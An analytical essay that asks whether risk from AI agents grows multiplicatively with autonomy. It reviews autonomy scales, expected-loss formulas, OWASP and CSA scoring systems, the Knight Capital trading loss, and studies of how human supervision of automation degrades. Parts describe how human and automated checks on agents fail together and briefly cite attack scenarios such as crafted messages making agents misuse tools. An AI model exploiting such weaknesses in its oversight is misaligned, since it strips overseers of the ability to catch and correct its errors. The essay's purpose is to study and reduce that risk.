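# Does risk grow multiplicatively as AI agents gain autonomy?

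## The claim and what multiplicative growth would mean

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by planning and carrying out its own steps, such as searching the web, running code or sending messages. Its autonomy is how much it does without a person directing or approving its actions. A developer can set the same agent to ask for approval before every step, only before risky steps, or never. Many writers hold that risk rises with autonomy, and some write as though each increase in autonomy multiplies the risk. The second claim is much stronger because it specifies how risk grows, and only measurements at several levels of autonomy could support it.

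### The claim as its proponents put it

The best-known statement comes from Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they write that "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise from the system". They rank agents on five levels, according to how much of a program's course the AI model decides:

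- **Simple processor:** the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. The program might just print it.
- **Router:** the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote.
- **Tool call:** the model picks a function to run and the inputs to give it.
- **Multi-step agent:** the model decides which step comes next and whether to go on at all.
- **Fully autonomous agent:** the model writes new code and runs it.

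Developers should not build the last kind, they argue, while agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

Mitchell and colleagues based this view on published claims about what agents can do and about their benefits and harms, which they collected from industry surveys, case studies, news articles and product pages. They drew fourteen values from these claims, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and reasoned about what happens to each as the level of autonomy rises. They conclude that risk increases for privacy, safety and security, and they expect both risks and benefits to grow for efficiency and relevance. They trace some problems, such as unfair outcomes that stem from training data, to the underlying model and expect them at every level. They do not count incidents or compare rates of harm between levels, so their analysis supports the claim that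 risk rises with autonomy but does not show how fast.

One of their arguments suggests that risk may not grow steadily. On the lower four levels, developers control what code the agent can reach and can, for instance, block its contact with outside parties. On the top level, the agent writes and runs its own code, which can open breaches that no developer foresaw. If they are right, security risk might change little across the lower four levels and then jump at the top one. Their scale also differs a little from a ranking by supervision, since an agent on the top level could still wait for a person's approval before each run of its code.

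Two years earlier, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) had made a more guarded case. It names four traits that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination: underspecification (the system receives a goal without instructions on how to reach it), directness of impact (it acts on the world with no person in between), goal-directedness and long-term planning. The paper distinguishes agency from autonomy, which corresponds mostly to directness of impact. Many factory robots, for example, have a lot of autonomy because they run for long periods with no operator, but they have no agency in the paper's sense because they stay inside the factory and affect only the product.

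Chan and colleagues anticipate slow damage spread across society, a loss of collective control over decisions, more power for the few who build the systems, and harms that nobody has identified yet. They also ask for ways to measure agency, so that researchers can study when it causes or accompanies harm. So in 2023 they treated the strength of the link between agency and harm as an open question.

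Later statements mostly repeat the direction of the claim, that risk rises with autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, says that agents pose greater risks because they act autonomously, which gives people less chance to step in before a failure does damage. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes loss of oversight as a risk that "scales with the degree of autonomy granted". *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, states as a design rule that autonomy makes failures more severe. It bases this rule on the tools and approval gates at each stage, not on records of outages.

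*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) argues that rising autonomy changes the structure of the risks as well as their size. An agent with little autonomy may misuse a fixed script, while a highly autonomous one may build an unsafe plan from corrupted subgoals. A researcher needs a unit that fits both risks before saying that one is three times as large as the other.

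### Risk, exposure and severity

Risk, as engineers and insurers use the term, is expected harm, which is the probability of a harmful event times its severity (the size of the harm), for a stated amount of use. This amount of use is called exposure and is counted in units such as miles, flights, hours worked or agent actions, depending on the field. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems in deployment, calls for measuring severity on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and on which twice the number means twice the harm. Money, hours of outage and number of persons affected all qualify. A severity score from 1 to 5 does not, so we can't conclude from such scores that risk has doubled. The framework also allows for harm without a technical failure, as when a system works as intended or somebody misuses it.

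Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. Suppose one agent loses $1,000 once in every 100 actions, and another loses $10 million once in every million actions. Both have an expected loss of $10 per action. A small firm could budget for the $1,000 losses, but a single loss of $10 million might close it. The harm per action, the number of actions, and the severity of the worst outcomes therefore need separate treatment, and autonomy could raise some of them while lowering others.

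### Three readings of "multiplies"

The sentence "autonomy multiplies risk" can mean three things, and writers do not always say which they intend.

**Risk is the product of probability and severity.** *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) splits the probability into the chance that the system fails and the chance that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation. Such formulas help an analyst see where safeguards act, but they don't specify how risk changes from one level to the next. For example, if moving up a level doubles the severity of errors and halves their frequency, the risk stays the same.

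**Each level multiplies risk by a constant above 1.** This is the reading that data can confirm or refute. The risk ratio is the risk at one level divided by the risk at the level below, at equal exposure and under similar conditions. Growth is multiplicative if that ratio stays above 1 and is roughly the same at every step. If R₁ is the risk at the lowest level and r is the constant ratio, the risk at level k is R₁ × rᵏ⁻¹. Additive growth adds the same amount of risk at each step, so the ratio shrinks towards 1. In U-shaped growth, risk falls at first, perhaps because the agent makes fewer mistakes than a person, and rises later. The numbers below are invented and show harmful events of equal severity per million actions. The number after each comma is the ratio to the level below.

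| Level | Additive | Multiplicative | U-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20, ratio 2.0 | 20, ratio 2.0 | 5, ratio 0.5 |
| 3 | 30, ratio 1.5 | 40, ratio 2.0 | 10, ratio 2.0 |
| 4 | 40, ratio 1.3 | 80, ratio 2.0 | 20, ratio 2.0 |

Additive and multiplicative growth give the same values at levels 1 and 2, so a researcher who studied only those levels could not tell which kind of growth was occurring. In the U-shaped column, a researcher with data for only levels 2 to 4 would see risk double at each step and miss that level 2 is safer than level 1.

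**Total harm grows because autonomous systems act more often.** In another invented example, an agent that needs a person's approval for every step performs 100 actions a day, and 1 in 1,000 does harm. Without approval, it performs 2,000 a day, and 1 in 2,000 does harm. Risk per action has halved, but harmful actions have gone from one every ten days to one every day. That total matters to whoever bears the damage, but it rose because of greater exposure, so reporting it as a tenfold rise in the danger of autonomy confuses total harm with risk per action.

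*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) expresses a version of this reading as a formula. If each step has a probability h of a harmful action, and T steps pass before a person reviews the work, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. The paper concludes that risk "compounds with autonomy" and describes the growth as faster than proportional when h is small. The formula actually gives slower than proportional growth. With h at 1 in 1,000, the chance is 9.5% for 100 steps and 18.1% for 200, slightly less than double. From 1,000 steps to 2,000, it rises from 63% to 86%. The curve is nearly straight at first and then flattens, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

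Harm would grow faster than the number of steps only if h or the damage per error increased during the run. That could happen if an early mistake made later ones more likely or worse, and Mitchell and colleagues expect errors to cascade in multi-step agents. Their conjecture is reasonable, but a formula with a fixed h cannot show it.

### Why "per step" is ambiguous

Autonomy levels are ranks, and the distance between one rank and the next is undefined. *Recursive Governance* (2026), for example, uses an autonomy rating from 1 to 5 as an input to a risk score. At level 1, a person approves every action; at level 2, actions go ahead after a timeout unless somebody intervenes; at level 3, a person reads the logs daily; at level 4, a person sees only exceptions; and at level 5, nobody reviews individual actions. The order is sensible, but there is no reason to think the step from approval to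 a timeout is the same size as the step from daily logs to exceptions only.

The ratio of risk between adjacent levels depends on how many levels the scale has. If risk doubles between two levels and a committee then adds a level halfway between them, the same doubling takes two steps, at a ratio of about 1.4 each, even though the systems being rated haven't changed. Similarly, if risk at the top of a scale is eight times the risk at the bottom, the average ratio per step is 1.68 on a five-level scale, 1.52 on a six-level scale and 1.26 on a ten-level scale.

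Even whether the ratio is constant depends on where the boundaries between levels fall. On any smoothly rising risk curve, they can be placed so that each step multiplies risk by the same factor, or so that it does not. A finding of multiplicative growth therefore means little unless whoever designed the scale set the levels beforehand, on grounds other than risk. Moving the boundaries does not change whether risk rises or falls between two fully described arrangements, or by how much. A physical measure of autonomy, such as the number of actions between human checks, would also avoid the problem, because "per doubling of the interval" means the same thing to everyone.

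The scale most often used as a model comes from driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) sorts driving features into six levels according to who does what. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both, while the driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving while it is on, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 feature needs nobody to take over but works only in limited conditions, such as on certain roads or at certain speeds, and Level 5 has no such limits. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites these levels as an example of how a scale can serve as a basis for regulation, and traces the idea back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for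 remote-controlled undersea work. Scales for software agents have kept the format, including the one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which ranks agents by the role left to the user.

SAE International did not design its levels of driving automation to rank danger. The standard calls them "nominal, rather than ordinal", and warns that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. The levels are ordered only by how much of the driving the machine does. Manufacturers assign the level by design intent, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it. A Level 4 feature in a test car remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, so two cars at the same level can differ in whether a human supervises them. The level also doesn't depend on how people behave. SAE International notes that a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. One car may offer features at several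 levels, so an analyst has to know which one was on at the time of a crash.

### What evidence would count

A test of multiplicative growth needs risk figures for at least three levels of autonomy, because checking whether the ratio stays constant takes at least two ratios. Four or more levels would be better, since a U-shaped curve can easily look multiplicative when the lowest level is missing. The analyst has to divide by exposure unless it is equal across levels. The unit of exposure can decide the result, because an agent that takes more actions per task may look safer per action but worse per task. The definition of harm must also stay the same, because comparing minor crashes at one level with injuries at another does not give a risk ratio.

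The hardest requirement is comparing systems under similar conditions. A driving feature that works only on motorways faces different hazards from a person who drives everywhere. Srivastava and Sah add that organisations may test highly automated systems more thoroughly, which makes automation look safer than it is. Such systems may also handle more decisions and so meet more odd cases, which makes automation look riskier. The cleanest study design changes only the level of autonomy. This is feasible for software because, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues, developers can choose how autonomously an agent works without changing its capabilities or its environment. A researcher could run one agent on one set of tasks and vary only how often it must consult a person.

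The number of incidents also matters, because serious harm is rare and small counts give imprecise ratios. If 10 incidents occur at one level of autonomy and 20 at the next, over equal exposure, the ratio is 2, but the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.3, which is consistent with either no increase in risk or a quadrupling.

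## Risk models and scoring formulas that multiply by autonomy

Several risk models and scoring systems for AI take autonomy as an input. A formula can show which conditions would make risk multiply with each step up in autonomy, and how fast it would then grow. Testing whether risk does multiply requires figures on harm, which a formula cannot supply. Most of the numbers in these models and scoring systems come from their designers' judgement, not from records of harm.

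### The expected-loss formula

Srivastava and Sah offer the most developed model. For a single decision, they write:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

F is a failure of the system, H is harm, S is the size of the loss, and A is the automation level, which runs from 0 to 1. The vertical bar means "given", so the middle term is the chance that a failure leads to harm at automation level A. Only this term depends on A. If every failed output that takes effect does harm, it equals the chance that a failed output takes effect before anybody stops it. Engineers can reduce that chance directly, for instance with a faster kill switch or quicker error detection.

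One of the formula's two assumptions is that harm comes only from failures of the system. In the model, a loan officer who overrules a correct output and approves a bad loan therefore causes no loss. This leaves out the possibility that a machine might make fewer mistakes than the person it replaces, which is one of the main reasons risk might fall as automation rises.

The other assumption is that automation leaves the failure probability P(F) unchanged. That is plausible when one team builds and tests a model and another team later decides how much supervision it gets. It is less plausible for an agent on a long task, because a person who corrects the agent early may keep it out of situations where it would fail. Srivastava and Sah list this assumption among their open questions, along with whether severity changes with automation. If a step up in automation raised each of the three terms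 by half, expected loss would rise by a factor of about 3.4, but their model would include only the factor of 1.5 from the middle term.

They summarise the effect of automation as an elasticity, the percentage change in expected loss for a 1% increase in A. With an elasticity of 2, raising A by 1% raises the loss by about 2%. A constant elasticity multiplies the loss by the same ratio each time A doubles, whereas multiplicative growth would do so at each equal step in A. With an elasticity of 1, moving A from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 multiplies the loss by 2, then 1.5, then 1.33. This growth is additive, because each step adds the same amount. With an elasticity of 2, the ratios are 4, 2.25 and 1.78, which also shrink.

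Percentage changes in A also have to be meaningful, and it is not clear that they are. Srivastava and Sah set A equal to the largest of three scores: who makes the decision, how hard it is for people to override the system, and how slowly they detect failures. The decision score is 0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves and 1 if the system decides. Raising that score from 0 to 0.5 is an infinite percentage increase, yet it does not change A if the detection score is already 0.9.

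The paper doesn't measure elasticity, but one can be calculated from its worked example, which uses invented figures. A lender processes 1,000 loan applications a month, the system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. At A = 0.1, reviewers catch 85% of failures and the monthly loss is $225,000. At A = 0.9, 85% of failures get through and the loss rises to $1,275,000. Loss therefore grows about 5.7-fold as automation grows ninefold, an average elasticity of about 0.8, so it grows less than proportionally in this example.

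Srivastava and Sah also show that an organisation has a single cheapest level of automation if costs and the harm curve are convex, meaning that the curves never bend downwards as A rises. They assume rather than derive that the harm curve is convex. They leave open whether the true curve is a straight line, an S-shape or a sudden jump at some threshold, and neither of the last two is convex throughout. Even a convex curve need not be multiplicative, as the example with an elasticity of 2 shows. The chance that a failure causes harm also cannot exceed 1, so for it to double at each of four steps, it must start at no more than 1 in 16.

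### Knight Capital

Srivastava and Sah illustrate the model with Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Knight settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) puts the loss at over $460 million and describes the day in detail.

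Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old, defective function, which the new orders switched on. In response to 212 small customer orders, the server sent millions of orders to the market, because the part that should have stopped it no longer worked. Knight unintentionally ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares and $3.15 billion of short positions.

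To fit this into their formula, Srivastava and Sah set A at 0.9, use 0.9 as the chance that a failure causes harm, and estimate the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million. They then solve $440 million = P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million for P(F) and get a failure probability of 0.98 per deployment.

This inference does not work because $440 million is the loss from one deployment that went wrong, while the left side of the equation should be the average loss over many deployments, including those where nothing went wrong. A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 would give an expected loss of $450,000 per deployment and would be just as compatible with a single $440 million loss. The severity term should also be an average loss, not a maximum. The result is sensitive to these rough inputs, and using the SEC's figure of $460 million gives an impossible failure probability of 1.02.

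Srivastava and Sah imagine a safer arrangement with human approval for unusual orders and a kill switch that halts trading within five minutes. They set A at 0.3 and assume that the chance of harm after a failure falls from 0.9 to 0.15, or by 83%. The expected loss falls by the same 83%, to $74 million, so the result only restates the assumption. Had they set the chance of harm equal to A, as they did when A was 0.9, the loss would have been $147 million. They use the same 0.15 in the loan example, where A is 0.1.

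Halting trading after five minutes would also have differed from what the model describes, because it would have reduced the severity of the harm, which the model holds fixed when automation changes. If the loss had built up evenly, it would have been about $51 million by then.

The incident does support a narrower point about severity. The SEC notes that the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event if the right controls are missing. But people also contributed to the damage. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw unusual positions building up when trading began. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the defective function on those servers too.

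Ten months earlier, another automated system at Knight had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Software was placing the quotes or orders in both cases, but the later loss was about 60 times as large, so a single incident is a poor guide to the average loss at a given level of automation.

### More steps between checks

One way to give an agent more autonomy is to let it take more steps before a person looks at its work. If each step has the same probability p of doing harm, n steps in a row are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one step does harm is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the formula in the paper on financial stability.

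The table uses p = 0.001. The last column adds a made-up assumption that each step after the agent's first harmful mistake is ten times as likely to do harm.

| Steps between checks | Chance of at least one harmful step | Average number of harmful steps, p fixed | Average number if p rises tenfold after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 4.3 |
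| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 91 |

The relevant column depends on the task. If one bad step ruins the whole job, the right measure is the chance of at least one. If each bad step does its own damage, such as sending another customer the wrong refund, the average number of bad steps is a better measure. That average is n × p, so harm per step stays the same however long the agent runs. At equal exposure the risk ratio is exactly 1, so repetition alone does not make an autonomous step more dangerous than a supervised one.

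In the last column, where a mistake raises the risk at later steps, going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the average number of harmful steps by 30. This acceleration is temporary. In a very long run, the first mistake comes early, so nearly every step carries the higher risk and harm again grows in proportion to the number of steps. If an agent noticed and repaired its own errors, harm would grow more slowly than the number of steps. Controlled tests of software agents could show whether p stays fixed in practice.

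Srivastava and Sah raise a related possibility, that an agent's failures may compound over several actions before anyone detects them and so make the harm more severe. Somebody who finds a wrong ledger entry after one step can correct it. After 500 more steps, the agent may have paid invoices and filed reports based on that entry. Harm per step would then rise with the length of the run, but how steeply depends on the task and on how much of the damage people can reverse.

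### Fewer checks on each action

Removing safeguards between an agent's decision and its effect also increases autonomy, and in this case risk can grow by a constant factor with each safeguard removed. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 harmful errors per million actions, and three independent checks each stop 90% of the errors that reach them. With all three checks, 1 error gets through. With two, 10 get through, and with one, 100 do, so each check removed multiplies harm by 10.

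The result holds only if every check is equally good. If one stops only half of the errors, removing it only doubles the harm. The checks must also fail independently, so that an error that gets past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

Engineers call the opposite case a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards, or many copies of a system, at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a database of these events in nuclear plants. Its *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007) defines them as events in which two or more components fail or degrade because of a single shared cause, close enough in time to put the plant's safety function in doubt. The failures must also fall within the defined boundary of each component. Knight's staff caused something similar when their attempted fix spread the fault from one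 server to the other seven.

The usual way to model this is the beta-factor model, which splits a component's failures into an independent part and a shared part, with beta as the shared fraction. If each check misses 10% of errors and beta is 20%, then 2% of errors slip past every check, and each check independently misses another 8%. The table shows how many harmful errors get through per million actions and the ratio of each row to the one above.

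| Checks left | Independent (beta 0%) | Beta 5% | Beta 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5.9 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 10, ratio 10 | 14.1, ratio 2.4 | 26.5, ratio 1.3 |
| 1 | 100, ratio 10 | 100, ratio 7.1 | 100, ratio 3.8 |
| 0 | 1,000, ratio 10 | 1,000, ratio 10 | 1,000, ratio 10 |

With a beta of 20%, removing two of the three checks multiplies harm by about 5 instead of 100. The ratio shrinks because the agent with three checks is less safe than calculated by assuming that the checks fail independently, while the expected harm from an agent with no checks is unchanged. The growth is also no longer multiplicative, since removing the first check makes little difference but removing the last one still increases harm tenfold.

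Industry data suggest that analysts tend to underestimate beta. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommend beta values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier industry handbook. The number of shared failures varied widely between installations, and some had none for certain types of equipment.

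These figures describe valves and detectors, so they don't belong in a model of an AI agent. But software has common-cause failures too, and *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor model to the software in digital control systems. Checks on an AI agent could also share a weakness. For example, two reviewers who rely on the agent's own summary of its work will both miss whatever the summary leaves out. *Recursive Governance* points out that an outside provider can change an agent's underlying model even if the firm using the agent changes nothing. If an automated reviewer runs on the same model, one bad update could weaken both the agent and its reviewer at once.

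The removed-checks argument is the best theoretical support for multiplicative growth, but it applies only to a scale on which each step up removes one equally effective, independent check. The autonomy scales for agents are not built that way. A human reviewer may also stop far fewer than 90% of errors, in which case removing the reviewer increases risk much less than the table implies.

### Scores that include autonomy

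Organisations that have to rate an agent before they have any record of its failures often use a scoring formula, and some of these formulas multiply by autonomy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) calculates risk as criticality × autonomy × permission × impact, with each factor scored from 1 to 3. Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system, and permission is what the system can read or change.

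Raising autonomy from 1 to 2 doubles the score, and raising it from 2 to 3 multiplies it by 1.5. The ratio shrinks with each step, as in additive growth, even though the formula is a product. Autonomy also partly counts twice, because assessors are supposed to judge impact in light of the autonomy they have granted. The guidance's arithmetic is inconsistent in at least one place. An agent that can change access rules in a live system gets a score of 48, but the four factor scores listed for it, 3, 2, 3 and 3, multiply to 54.

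*Recursive Governance* calculates its score as 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score. Impact runs from 1 to 10, autonomy runs from 1 to 5, and the tool score, capped at 20, reflects the number and power of the agent's tools. Each autonomy level adds 6 points for an agent with an impact of 10, but only 1.2 for one with an impact of 2. It makes sense for autonomy to count for more when the stakes are higher, but the growth from level to level is again additive. With an impact of 10 and a tool score of 10, the total rises from 10 to 16, 22, 28 and 34. The designers chose the weights rather than fitting them to incidents. Other frameworks don't multiply at all. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, for example, takes an average over twelve risk dimensions.

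The strongest language about multiplication comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security. It released version 0.8 of its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) in March 2026, as Huang announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The document calls an agent's abilities, including its autonomy, a "force multiplier" for technical flaws. Its formula has two parts:

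uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The base score rates the technical flaw from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use for ordinary software. The factor sum adds up scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten traits of the agent, such as its tools, memory and autonomy. An agent gets 0 for autonomy if a human must approve everything it does, 0.5 if it acts alone only in non-critical settings, and 1 if it acts alone in live or critical systems. The threat multiplier reflects how far attackers have got in exploiting the flaw and is 0.97 by default. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones.

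Autonomy contributes little to the score in one of OWASP's examples. An attacker sends a crafted message through a customer service agent and causes the agents behind it to fail. The base score is 7.1 and the factor sum is 8, with autonomy at its maximum of 1. The uplift is 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 2.25, for a total of 9.35. Lowering autonomy by one notch, to 0.5, reduces the factor sum to 7.5 and the total to 9.21, a drop of 0.14 points, or 1.5%.

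The next table repeats the calculation for three of OWASP's scenarios, changing only the autonomy score and rounding to one decimal place as the system requires. OWASP scored autonomy as 1 in all three.

| Scenario | Base score | Autonomy 0 | Autonomy 0.5 | Autonomy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker makes an agent misuse its tools | 9.4 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Failure cascades between agents | 7.1 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
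| Agents leave missing or false logs | 5.3 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 8.3 |

None of these changes moves a scenario into a different severity band, and the first doesn't change the reported score. Raising autonomy by one step adds at most half a point, because autonomy is one of ten traits and the uplift fills only part of the gap between the base score and 10. Autonomy therefore adds least to the most severe flaws, whereas multiplying the base score by autonomy would add most to them.

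OWASP's main example is a database flaw with a base score of 8.0. OWASP says the flaw becomes critical in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor. Under the formula, raising autonomy from 0 to 1 would add only 0.19 points. The critical band starts at 9.0, and the agent needs a factor sum of about 5 to reach it, so several other traits have to be present too.

A small change in the score does not mean that autonomy has a small effect on harm. OWASP warns that an increase from 5.0 to 6.0 does not represent the same difference in real-world damage as an increase from 9.0 to 10.0, and that users should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. It also tells them not to average scores across findings, because an average of ordered ranks is not meaningful. Yet the factor sum divided by ten is itself an average of ten ordered ranks. OWASP set the 0.67 limit on mitigation by consensus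 and plans to adjust it once organisations report how well their safeguards work.

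## Experiments on people supervising automation

The calculations with removable checks assumed that each check stops a fixed share of errors, but a human check may not. If people get worse at supervising a machine as it takes over more of their work, more autonomy both removes some human control and weakens the rest. In Srivastava and Sah's formula, this would raise the chance that a failure leads to harm, perhaps sharply at one level of autonomy and hardly at all at the next. Researchers have tested for decades whether supervision declines this way, in pilots, plant operators and students, and more recently in people who oversee software agents.

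### Why supervision might get harder

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic argument on this subject. It discusses industrial control rooms, where a computer runs the process and an operator watches it and takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. Bainbridge argued that people can do the remaining job well only if they are also doing the part that was automated.

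One reason is that physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. An operator who has spent years watching a computer may control the plant like a novice. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, which calls for more skill than usual.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over at once has no time for that and has to act on very little information.

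Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 in which even motivated people could not effectively watch a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but someone still has to notice if it stops working.

Even an attentive operator would miss some faults. A computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster, so the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that operators should either run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. She added that operators may need the most training for the most successful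 systems, which rarely require their help.

Her paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. It gives a reason to expect supervision to get worse as automation improves, but it doesn't establish how steeply or at what point. To find out, researchers needed a way to describe how much of a job a machine was doing.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) started from the view that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. They divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. Software that handles invoices, for example, might collect them, flag one that doesn't match an order, decide to withhold payment, and withhold it. A firm could automate the first two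 functions completely and leave the other two to a clerk.

This model also shows why a single scale of automation can mislead. A system that does more than another at every stage is clearly more automated. But the model gives no way to rank a system that fully automates the analysis against one that half-automates the decision.

### What 18 experiments found

Researchers expect more automation to help while it works and do more damage when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later paper by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises and defends the meta-analysis. The two papers have three authors in common, out of the four who wrote the meta-analysis.

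Every experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. A higher degree could mean automating a later stage, automating a stage more fully, or automating more stages. The experiments measured different things, such as seconds to find a fault or the share of correct decisions, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and correlated the ranks. A correlation of 1 means a measure always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

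| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and a person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it themselves | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, the results follow the lumberjack pattern, but individual results vary. People did worse after more automation in five of the nine takeover experiments, and there was little or no effect in the other four. Situation awareness, which means knowing what a system is doing and where it is heading, fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

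Six experiments compared automation that only informs people with automation that also recommends or takes an action. Across that boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, while the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people keep their knowledge of the situation fresh by choosing actions themselves. For a software agent, the boundary would fall roughly between summarising a mailbox and proposing replies. If people lose most of their ability to recover at that one step, harm should jump there and change less at other steps, which would not be multiplicative growth.

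The −0.90 correlation, however, appears to come from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not test a takeover after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both experiments, which found correlations of −0.82 and −1. A rank correlation also gives the direction of an effect but not its size. It would be −1 whether people took one second or ten minutes longer to recover. These figures therefore cannot be used to calculate a risk ratio for this step or any other.

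*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment comparing pilots' performance under manual control, partial automation and full automation. With partial automation, a computer found and identified a target, but the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots made more tracking errors under manual control than in either automated condition. In a monitoring task, they responded faster with partial automation than with full automation. This fits the idea that leaving the final choice to a person keeps that person alert, although slower responses do not necessarily lead to harm.

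### The dispute over professional operators

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Trained crews might cope better, because they know the equipment well and have practised for emergencies. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) looked for the trade-off in four earlier studies that used nuclear control-room simulators.

In one of the four studies, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while crews helped it through failures. The researchers found 17 probable cases of a crew losing track of what the plant was doing, but on closer review they did not find the expected drop in performance. The study had no low-automation condition, so it is weak evidence about a trade-off. In another, from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on workload, situation awareness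 or performance after a failure. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, and they could choose not to use the automated system.

A third study, from 1998, raises a different problem, which is how to measure the level of automation. Experts had rated six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce those ratings from technical records of what the automatic systems did, for how long, and how often people stepped in. They could not match the experts' ratings, and by changing the formula they could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios. They concluded that the level of automation may be impossible to separate from the work itself. If so, the results of a study that compares harm between levels in a real workplace may depend heavily on how the researcher assigns those levels.

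The fourth study became the centre of the dispute. Licensed crews worked through operating procedures on a full-scale simulator, using software that automated the procedures to different degrees, and a pressure-relief valve stuck open. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. Automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure.

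Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. They objected mainly that the valve failed while the support software kept working. Working software that helps crews manage faults might well help them with a stuck valve. They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had only eight crews and did not measure routine performance. The operators also reported more trouble staying in control as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect.

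Jamieson and Skraaning's argument also has some force. The stuck valve stopped the automated procedure from continuing, so the crews lost its help partway through. Jamieson and Skraaning later added results from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response times or task performance, which partly answers the complaint about sample size. The added results don't answer the main objection, because the software never misled the crews, and recovering from a tool that stops is easier than noticing that a tool is wrong.

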